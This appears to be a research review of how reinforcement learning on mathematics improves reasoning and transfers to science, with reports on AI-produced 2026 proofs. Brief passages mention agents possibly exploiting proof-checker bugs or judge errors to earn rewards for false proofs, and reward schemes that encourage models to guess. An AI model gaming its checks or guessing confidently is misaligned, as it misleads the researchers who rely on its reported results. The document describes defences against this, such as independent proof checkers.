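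Human graders can disagree about what counts as a proof. In an evaluation that xAI commissioned, Epoch AI questioned one of Grok 4 Heavy's solutions to a problem about sharing cupcakes. The problem required each cupcake to go to one person, but the solution proved only that a fair division existed if cupcakes could be split. In a June 2026 test of research-level proofs, some answers were close to the line between minor and serious flaws, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

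Some models have also become better at recognising when they have no proof. MathArena tests this by prompting models to prove statements that recent papers have shown to be false. On the August 2026 set, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said it could not prove it in the other 91. No open model scored higher than a program that always declined to answer would have.

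Formal proofs of research results remain harder. In Lean, Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47.2% of the statements from new papers in September 2026, and GPT-6.1 Sol proved 35.8%. These figures also depend on skill in writing Lean, so they do not directly measure how well the models prove the same statements in ordinary language.

### Harder problems, combined skills and new methods

Frontier models' scores do not show which kinds of generalisation reinforcement learning improves, because these models also receive many other kinds of training. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *OMEGA*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 generated problems at a time and tested it on problems that differed from the training problems in a controlled way.

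| What changed | Training problem | Test problem | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a 12-sided polygon | Often a clear gain |
| Combination of skills | Find the greatest common factor of two integers, or the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials | Little or no gain |
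| Method | Count the five-letter words that a few given letters can form, by listing cases | Count the n-letter words from three letters, each available n − 1 times | Almost no gain |

The last test problem is easy to solve by counting all possible words and subtracting those that aren't allowed. With no limit on how often each letter is used, there are 3ⁿ words of length n. Only three of them exceed the limit, by using one letter n times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3. Listing cases takes far longer as n grows.

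The gains on harder problems varied by subject. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points on problems of the trained difficulty and by 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Training on more difficult problems did not always help. For greatest common factors, accuracy at the fifth difficulty level stayed at 3% even after training on the first four.

Training the model on two skills separately rarely taught it to combine them. Accuracy on the separate skills often exceeded 69% after training, but accuracy on problems that combined them usually rose by only a few points. This is consistent with Qu's finding that models do not improve at combining steps if they never produce a complete solution during training.

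Training sometimes made the model less flexible. On matrix rank problems, its accuracy rose by 56 percentage points when the familiar method worked, but fell from 70% to 40% when a different method was better.

Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, offer a possible explanation. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on MATH and had a language model judge separately whether each solution had the right plan and whether it carried out the plan correctly. Even the 0.5-billion-parameter model usually produced a valid plan. Reinforcement learning mainly improved execution, and the trained model solved none of the test problems that the original had failed on every attempt. More reliable execution can help a lot when a model can already produce the right plan, but it does not help when the problem needs an unfamiliar one.

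These results come from small models and short training runs, so they do not show the limits of current systems. The tests may also make generalisation look better than it is. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) points out that OMEGA's problems come from familiar fields such as algebra and geometry, so similar problems may have appeared in pre-training.

### Failures caused by the test

Sun and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini on increasingly complex problems, and accuracy eventually fell to nearly zero. The researchers calculated that the models had enough room to write out their solutions, which suggests that length limits did not cause the drop. One counting problem that no model solved needed only 36 intermediate results with an efficient method.

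DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on matrix problems seem to have a different cause. As the matrices grew, calculation fell from about 65% of its reasoning to below 40%, and the model guessed more, though its calculations did not become less accurate. A larger output limit might not prevent these failures.

In other tests, limits on tool use and tokens did lower scores. MathArena originally allowed 20 uses of its code tool on a set of programming-based mathematics problems. Increasing the limit to 200 raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 25% to 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 often reached its token limit on hard competition problems until the researchers changed a setting.

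Dekoninck and colleagues collected 24 problems that leading models had failed, but closer checking showed that flaws made half of them unsolvable. Choosing problems because every model fails them makes such errors more likely to end up in a test.

Comparisons with people are often weak too. Sun and colleagues contrast their model's trouble combining skills with the way mathematicians work, citing Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. But one exceptional mathematician's proof doesn't show how well people would do on OMEGA's problems. Yu, Zhou and colleagues had experts check their altered problems, but did not measure how much people's accuracy fell when the numbers changed. Competitions provide human scores, but contestants work under different conditions from models. Epoch AI describes an HMMT problem that Grok 4 solved with a quadruple integral, which a contestant would probably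 not have had time to calculate.

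## Transfer from mathematics to science and other tasks

Training a model on mathematics often improves its performance on science questions too. This is very useful to developers because most scientific questions are harder to check than mathematics problems. The gain depends on the starting model, the test and the training method. In two trials with the same base model and almost the same mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised the GPQA Diamond score by 15 points in one and by 5 in the other.

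### An audit of open models

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics and two other groups of tasks. The first group covered other kinds of reasoning: GPQA Diamond, programming (LiveCodeBench), planning (ACPBench) and exam questions for healthcare specialists (HeadQA). The second covered tasks that need little reasoning, such as following precise instructions (IFEval) and answering questions about a passage (CoQA).

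To compare models, they calculated the average relative gain over the starting model in each group g of tests b:

ΔR_g = mean over b of (R_b,model − R_b,base) / R_b,base

They then divided it by the gain in mathematics to get the Transferability Index:

TI_g = 100 · ΔR_g / ΔR_math

If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50% on average and its other reasoning scores by 10%, the index for other reasoning is 20. A negative index means the other scores fell as the mathematics scores rose.

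On tasks that need little reasoning, the index was negative for all nine listed models that had learned from worked solutions and positive for five of the six trained with reinforcement learning. On other kinds of reasoning, the two groups' results overlapped. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, which learned from worked solutions, had an index of 33, compared with 10 and 16 for two of the models trained with reinforcement learning.

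These models differed in their starting points as well as their training methods. All six reinforcement learning models started from base models, while seven of the nine fine-tuned ones started from models that could already follow instructions and so had more abilities that training could weaken.

### The controlled trial and a replication

Huan and colleagues therefore trained one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in both ways on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For fine-tuning, they used only those solutions from a larger Qwen model that reached the right answer. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded right answers. Cheng and colleagues later repeated the comparison with the same base model and problems from the same collection.

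The table gives scores in per cent. The columns marked 2025 are from the original trial and those marked 2026 from the replication.

| Test | Base, 2025 | Fine-tuned, 2025 | RL, 2025 | Base, 2026 | Fine-tuned, 2026 | RL, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 |
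| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 | 36.1 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 | 11.8 | 1.6 | 53.6 |

In the original trial, reinforcement learning improved or kept the base model's scores in programming and instruction following, while fine-tuning lowered them. The two methods scored less than two points apart on GPQA Diamond, or about four of the 198 questions. Fine-tuning scored higher on the planning test.

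The jump in planning is misleading. The base model scored 10.7% in the original trial but 54.3% in the replication, so its low score probably reflects the answer format or test set-up more than an inability to plan. The planning test also largely determines the index for other reasoning. Calculated from the published scores, that index is about 84 for reinforcement learning and 86 for fine-tuning, although the paper reports 80 and 69. Without the planning test, the figures would be about 15 and −1. The paper also reports that the reinforcement learning model averaged 60.0 on the four other reasoning tests, but the individual scores average 51.0. The individual scores are therefore a better guide than the summary figures.

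The replication confirmed that fine-tuning can badly damage programming and instruction following, but its results for reinforcement learning were less favourable. After reinforcement learning, the GPQA Diamond score rose by only 5 points, compared with 14 after fine-tuning, and the IFEval score fell by almost 7. The reinforcement learning run also improved much less on the AIME, so there was less gain to transfer. When Cheng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 12B, which had already been through post-training, its GPQA Diamond score fell from 38.1% to 35.9% with reinforcement learning and to 32.8% with fine-tuning.

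Training on mathematics also lowered the Qwen model's score on WildGuardTest, a safety test that includes harmful requests a model should refuse. The score fell from 74.0% to 66.3% after reinforcement learning and to 24.5% after fine-tuning. Some of this loss may come from the test's limit of 4,096 tokens per response, which may be too few for a model that has learned to reason at length. Under the same limit, both fine-tuned models scored zero on a science test, more likely because their answers were unfinished or badly formatted than because they had lost all their knowledge.

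### Drift from the base model

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves a model from its starting point, which they measured with KL divergence. On the MATH subset, the divergence was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after one version of fine-tuning. On IFEval, which is unrelated to the training problems, it was 0.019 and 0.283. When asked for a resignation email, the fine-tuned model produced 158 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently, compared with 14 for the reinforcement learning model. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Hmm".

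In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested the explanation by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with many settings each for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models lost much of their earlier ability as they got better at the new task, while the reinforcement learning models lost almost none. Drift on the new task predicted forgetting fairly well regardless of method (R² = 0.71).

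Reinforcement learning drifts less because it learns from answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 50% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcement learning might cut the wrong answer to 1% and keep the ratio of A to B, for a KL divergence of about 1.2. Fine-tuning on B alone might raise B to 98% and leave A and the wrong answer at 1% each. The model would be right just as often, but the divergence would be about 3.2.

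Fine-tuning can avoid this problem if its examples are close to what the model would already write. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the outputs of one trained with reinforcement learning, they got the same balance of learning and forgetting as with reinforcement learning. But drift explains only part of forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between the two.

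A small drift can also hurt if it suppresses methods that other tasks need. In Cheng and colleagues' simplified model, training on mathematics strengthens the methods that work there and suppresses the rest, so the trained model can do better on science questions that need a strengthened method but fail those that need a suppressed one. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved other skills better than fine-tuning, but brought only limited gains outside mathematics.

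Earlier comparisons may also have given fine-tuning too little data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and averaged its scores on 12 tests of general reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which sampled eight solutions per problem, raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse. Fine-tuning nearly matched reinforcement learning when it used the same number of correct solutions, about 39,000, and matched it when the researchers added 98,000 incorrect ones. They suggest that the incorrect solutions still contained useful steps, and that larger sets of solutions help because they include more of the rarer methods.

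The best fine-tuned model did better than the reinforcement learning model, but 90% of its training solutions came from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved. Answer format probably affected these results too. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing would give about 10%, the base model scored 9.2% and several fine-tuned models scored about 1%.

### Mathematics alone or several subjects

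If mathematics transfers to science, adding science problems should help more, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) compared models after reinforcement learning on different collections of problems. The table gives their GPQA Diamond scores in per cent. The last column is for the paper's own collection, which covers advanced mathematics and physics.

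| Base model | Before training | Mathematics only | Several subjects | Mathematics and physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.4 | 37.3 | 36.6 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.1 | 44.6 | 41.0 | 43.6 |

Both models scored slightly higher after training on mathematics alone than after training on the broader mixture. The training runs also differed in other ways, so these small gaps are weak evidence about which data is better. Qwen3-4B started below the 25% expected from guessing, so much of its 26-point gain must come from learning to give a usable answer.

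*When Domains Interact* (2026) used the same 4-billion-parameter base model and found that training on other subjects partly improved GPQA scores, while logic and puzzle scores rose mainly with their own training data. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) trained a reasoning model on science questions alone, with a language model grading the answers, and found no meaningful improvement on GPQA Diamond. The paper suggests that the questions may have covered too little science or that the grades may have been unreliable.

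In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding physics problems to mathematics training improved results in chemistry, engineering and law, compared with training on mathematics alone. Training on mathematics first and physics second worked better than mixing the two, and problems that combined a physics question with a mathematics question worked best. These combined problems may help because scientific calculations often require both subjects.

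Training on one subject can also reduce a model's performance in another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved puzzle solving but often reduced programming scores. In the Qwen3-14B trials, however, mathematics training improved programming scores. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems, the model's scores rose on AIME, GPQA Diamond, the planning test and programming, but its IFEval score fell further, to 56.7%.

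Developers combine subjects in different ways. According to *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were trained on several subjects in one reinforcement learning run, while the developers of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash trained separate models and then merged them. The order of training also matters for open-ended tasks. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on checkable mathematics and then on chat kept its mathematics gains and acquired most of the benefits of chat training.

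### Knowledge and reasoning

A science question often needs a fact that reasoning alone cannot supply. To work out how much of a sample of iodine-131 remains after 24 days, a model has to know that the isotope's half-life is about 8 days. The rest is simple arithmetic. Three half-lives have passed, so about one eighth remains. Training on mathematics can make this calculation more reliable, but it does not teach the model the half-life.

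*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) gave models the relevant facts along with the question and found that recalling the right knowledge was a major bottleneck. Even models fine-tuned for reasoning still improved when they received the facts. Writing out the reasoning helped models recall what they knew, which is one way that training on mathematics could improve performance in science without adding scientific knowledge.

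Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised HeadQA scores by only 1 to 3 points, which fits this account. In the replication, however, the researchers scored this test from the probabilities of the answer options, so the model could not reason before answering. Fine-tuning on the large dataset behind DASD-4B-Thinking showed the same contrast between subjects, raising scores much more on the AIME than on GPQA Diamond.

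Multiple-choice questions can hide weak reasoning as well as missing knowledge. Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from mathematics and engineering questions whose answers were formulas or similar expressions. Accuracy fell by about 10% to 20%, even for strong models. A model could work backwards from the options to find one that fitted, but without them it sometimes made false assumptions and derived a wrong formula.

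### Rewards for answers that are hard to check

Many scientific answers are formulas or explanations, which a simple text match cannot grade. Usually, a language model compares the response with the reference answer instead. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to grade science answers and kept fixed rules for mathematics.

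Aggarwal and colleagues tested such judges on cases where OpenAI's o3 and a rule-based program disagreed about whether two answers were equivalent. o3 was right in 94% of the 168 cases where pairs of human annotators agreed. These cases were deliberately difficult, so the rule-based program would do much better on ordinary answers.

Researchers built a training set of about 249,000 graduate-level problems in mathematics and physics. A language model wrote the problems and attempted each one eight times, and the researchers kept an answer only if at least five attempts agreed on it. Reinforcement learning on this set improved several smaller models' performance on questions from other sources. But if the language model repeatedly made the same mistake on a problem, the reference answer could still be wrong, and training would reward that mistake.

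*RLPR* (2025) trains a model without a judge. The reward is the average probability that the model itself assigns to the words of the reference answer after reasoning, adjusted for the probability it would assign without reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.0% on MMLU-Pro with this method, higher than a similar model trained with a separate 1.5-billion-parameter judge.

For longer explanations, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a checklist for each question. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria from a reference answer, and a second model checked responses against them. In one version, the reward was

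r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The weight wⱼ is 1.0 for an essential point, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake.

A rubric for the question "Why does ice float?" might give credit for stating that ice is less dense than water (essential, weight 1.0), explaining how its molecules are arranged (important, 0.7), giving a density (optional, 0.3) and not blaming trapped air (a common mistake, 0.9). A response that does everything except explain the arrangement scores (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9)/2.9 = 0.76.

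Another version gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single mark, and this worked best overall. On GPQA Diamond, models trained this way scored up to 7% higher (relative) than models trained with a judge that had no rubric or reference answer. The advantage over a judge that saw the reference answer was small. In a separate test on 1,000 medical conversations, the model scored 23.9% when trained with a judge that had neither, 31.7% when the judge had the reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge had rubrics based on reference answers. Rubrics written without reference answers gave only 32.0%, so much of the benefit of rubrics came from the expert knowledge in the reference answers.

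Rubrics can also supplement answer checking. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps even when the final answer is right. It also cites a study in which using checkable rewards for some questions and rubric rewards for others worked better than using either type alone.

Judges are less reliable when they have to decide whether a factual statement is true. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained judges to check answers to everyday questions sentence by sentence. For example, a source might say that *1984* came out in 1949, and an answer might wrongly conclude that Orwell wrote it that year. The best judge had an F1 score of only 0.34 for finding incorrect sentences. A model can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, just as it can exploit errors in mathematical verifiers.

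### Simulated physics

A simulator can calculate an answer without a human-written reference answer or a language model. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) generated random arrangements of blocks, pulleys, springs and other objects, ran them in the physics simulator MuJoCo and turned the results into questions. A question might ask for a block's speed after three seconds. The model earned a reward if its answer was within 5% of the simulated value.

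Some questions could be solved with a shortcut. For example, a model might treat a block and the movable wedge it sits on as one object and still get the right number. To find such questions, the researchers removed parts of each arrangement or fixed them together, then reran the simulation. They discarded the questions whose answers stayed the same, about 15% of the total.

After training on about 6,400 questions, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 5.7% to 13.2% on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, and the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 19.8% to 25.2%. A stronger model, Qwen3-30B, rose from 35.6% to 40.0% after a shorter training run. That gain is only three or four problems, but all five models tested improved. The 32-billion-parameter model also gained 17.9 points on mechanics questions from an Indian entrance exam and improved on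 the AIME and MATH mathematics benchmarks.

Mechanics suits this method because a few laws cover a huge range of problems and software can simulate them accurately. Biology has no equally reliable general simulator. The rbio1 project, cited in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026), uses predictive models of biological systems, called biological world models, as "soft verifiers". The reward can be only as accurate as these models' predictions.

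### How much training on checkable answers explains

By 2025, leading models had passed the 65% that human specialists score on GPQA. Aggarwal and colleagues report that o3 scored 82.3% on GPQA Diamond and Qwen3-235B scored 74.3%. On their own test of 2,558 advanced problems, whose answers must be equations, matrices or similar objects, o3 scored 62.9% and Qwen3-235B scored 55.6%. The leading models of late 2026 are stronger than either, so these figures are best read as a lower bound on current ability.

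Comparing models that share a base gives the best estimate of what later training contributed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero outscored DeepSeek-V3, which had the same base model, by almost 17 points on GPQA Diamond. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning included science questions, so the difference cannot be attributed to mathematics alone. Qwen3-14B-Base gained between 5 and 15 points when trained only on mathematics.

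Pre-training and mid-training account for much of the rest. The Nemotron 3.5 Super base model performed about as well as the specialists before any post-training, and exam-style science questions in the training data can raise a base model's GPQA score by 10 points or more. Developers of o3 and other closed models have not published enough to separate the contributions of scientific text, practice questions and reinforcement learning.

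## Reports from deployed systems: competitions, research mathematics and science

In 2025 two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By December 2026 AI systems had solved hundreds of open research problems, and a mathematician working with one of them had proved the Riemann hypothesis. These results are the best evidence of what whole systems can now do, but it is hard to infer from them which stage of training produced that ability, because the developers have published little about how they trained the models.

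### The 2025 Olympiad

The Olympiad has six problems that require proofs. In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of them and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Scientific American reported that a Google DeepMind system got the same score and that 26 of the 630 human contestants did better. AlphaProof had worked in Lean a year earlier, but both 2025 systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

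Public models did far worse on the same problems. MathArena tested five, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and o3, and none produced a completely correct solution, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*.

Both companies credited reinforcement learning. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei wrote in his announcement that the result came from general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation at answering time. He added that proofs had required going beyond rewards from simple checks. Google DeepMind said it used new reinforcement learning techniques with data on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. It also gave the model a collection of good solutions and some general hints.

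These statements fit the evidence from open models, which wrote poor proofs after training on final answers and better ones after training with a proof grader. But neither company published its rewards, its data or its model's score before reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how much reinforcement learning contributed.

### Open problems in 2026

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February challenge that gave entrants a week to answer ten research questions with their models. Mathematicians had chosen questions unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

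In May an OpenAI model made progress on Paul Erdős's problem of how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The familiar construction is a square grid. The model built a lattice in a higher dimension and mapped it down to the plane, which gave more unit-distance pairs (Scientific American, *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and one of them, Will Sawin, has already improved the construction.

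The table lists the main results since September.

| Date (2026) | Result | Who or what did the work | Form of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | A smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can break down | About 10,000 OpenAI agents, with guidance from staff | Lean |
| 6 October | 372 groups of results on open problems | Mostly one OpenAI agent given one prompt | Lean for 42% |
| Late October | Quantum Yang–Mills theory exists | An internal OpenAI model | Lean, with five experts checking the statement |
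| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis | A mathematician working with Claude | Lean and several other proof checkers |
| 2 December | One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | Google DeepMind agents and one mathematician | Lean |

### OpenAI's agents and single prompts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unbounded speed in finite time. It also describes the search for the proof in unusual detail.

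Some groups of agents were asked to prove that the motion always stays smooth, and others to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass useful ideas between the groups. The successful group wrote about 130 billion tokens and found its proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

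This was a large search that people directed at several points. The October release needed much less search and human direction. OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result.

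That announcement gives no total, and press counts vary depending on what is counted. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted 722 papers into 372 groups. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) treats these groups as 372 problems. By OpenAI's account, the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

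Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that a typical result took 1 to 20 million tokens. By that estimate, the Navier–Stokes proof took at least 6,500 times as many.

One of the October papers concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis places them all at exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had excluded only a thin, narrowing region along each edge of the strip. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, which excludes a quarter of the strip.

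The paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, and describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Coverage theory allows for this kind of novelty, in which a model combines familiar steps in an order nobody had written down. One example cannot show how often the models do this, or whether they also find ideas with no close precedent.

Another paper considers equations such as y² = x³ − 2 and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Using earlier results lets a model prove more, but an error in any of them would undermine the later proof.

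### Checking what a theorem means

Yang–Mills theories describe how particles such as the carriers of the strong nuclear force interact. OpenAI's result shows that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the mass gap, is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, explain that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but that it was harder to determine "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem OpenAI first submitted was slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission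 passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

The Riemann hypothesis did not raise the same difficulty, because Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of it that experts had vetted. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later on four grounds:

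1. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. Two independent tools found that the theorem in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The fourth test guards against bugs in Lean itself. In 2026 AI models became good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not seen an agent try this without being asked. He still wrote a checker that is formally proved correct, and the community used it on Alpöge's code. Such bugs would also matter during training, since a model could exploit them to earn rewards for false proofs.

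Alpöge's proof took months of expert guidance. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) relays his account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result is therefore evidence of what a specialist and a model can do together, not of what Claude could have done with a single prompt.

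### The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If √−5 is allowed, then 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class group of a number system measures how badly unique factorisation fails there. Its 5-torsion consists of the elements whose fifth power is the identity, and there are always 1, 5, 25 or a higher power of 5 of them.

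In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that this number averages exactly 2 across imaginary quadratic fields, the number systems formed by adding the square root of a negative number. If the number were always either 1 or 5, an average of 2 would mean that it was 5 for a quarter of the fields.

Google DeepMind's 191-page paper proves that the average for 5-torsion is exactly 2. The corresponding result for 3-torsion dates from 1971, but for 5-torsion nobody had previously shown even that the average stays bounded, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). Agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 produced the proof, with the number theorist Carlo Pagano as the only human collaborator. One of the two agent systems, Cogentic, then wrote the main theorems in Lean.

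### What developers have disclosed about training

These accounts describe the search for a proof much more fully than the training of the model. OpenAI said that it had been training the model it used for Navier–Stokes since 28 August and that training was still under way. It switched its agents to a newer version during the search. It did not describe the data or rewards, or say how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Its October announcement does not describe the training either. Anthropic has not disclosed what part reinforcement learning played in Claude's contribution to the Riemann proof, nor has Google DeepMind for the internal Gemini 4.

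OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes argument in ordinary mathematical language. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating it into a formal Lean proof and checking it. Lean therefore confirmed a finished argument and did not guide the search. The agents' model may still have received Lean rewards during its earlier training, but OpenAI has not discussed this.

Open problems remove the simplest form of contamination, because no complete solution exists for a model to memorise, but a model can still encounter partial ideas. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents, for example, could read a stored copy of the internet. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on a closely related problem. OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products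 had helped improve its models.

Even with a full account of the search, researchers could not tell which stage of training mattered without running the same search with the base model, or with versions that had different amounts of post-training. None of the developers has reported such a comparison.

### How often the systems fail

Developers can announce solved problems without reporting failed attempts. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

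OpenAI disclosed more in October. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and reported progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. The model failed to solve most of the problems, but fully solving about 6% is remarkable for open problems that mathematicians considered worth solving.

OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results. For the others, outsiders can't tell whether the model succeeded on the first try or after many, so the 6% is neither a pass@1 nor a pass@k for a known k. The Navier–Stokes effort has the same limitation. OpenAI first tried all the open Millennium problems, but moved agents from the others to Navier–Stokes once it looked the most promising. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of how the system would have done on the rest.

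Ability also varies between kinds of task. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer a factual question correctly. It reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). But an earlier version of Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement in MathArena's August test.

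Rewards for correct answers may encourage guessing. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Argon's low rate shows that a model can be strong at mathematics without guessing so often. The developers have not published enough about their rewards to explain the difference.

### From mathematics to physics

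The Yang–Mills proof is the closest of these results to natural science. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), OpenAI's October announcement also covered quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the strong force) and a unified theory that would describe the Standard Model of particle physics at extremely small scales. The committee was still assessing this further material in late November.

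A proof assistant can confirm that such a theory is mathematically consistent, but only observation can show whether it describes nature. Two consistent theories may predict different particles, in which case at most one can be right. Evidence from observation can also come before the proof. DoNews lists four Nobel Prizes in Physics, from 1979 to 2013, for work that depends on Yang–Mills theory, all awarded before anyone had proved that the theory was well defined.

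The Navier–Stokes result is similarly limited because it is a discovery about a model of nature. A real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so the proof identifies conditions under which the equations stop describing the fluid. Engineers would need experiments or finer simulations to learn what an actual fluid does under those conditions.

This difference affects training as well as checking. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts that a program could grade. A laboratory could not test millions of hypotheses nearly as quickly, and an experiment can fail because of a contaminated sample even when the hypothesis is right. Simulators avoid the delay but can check only what follows from laws that people already know. The 2026 proofs are therefore good evidence that AI can contribute to the mathematical parts of science, but much weaker evidence that it can discover new facts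 by experiment.

### Solving problems and understanding them

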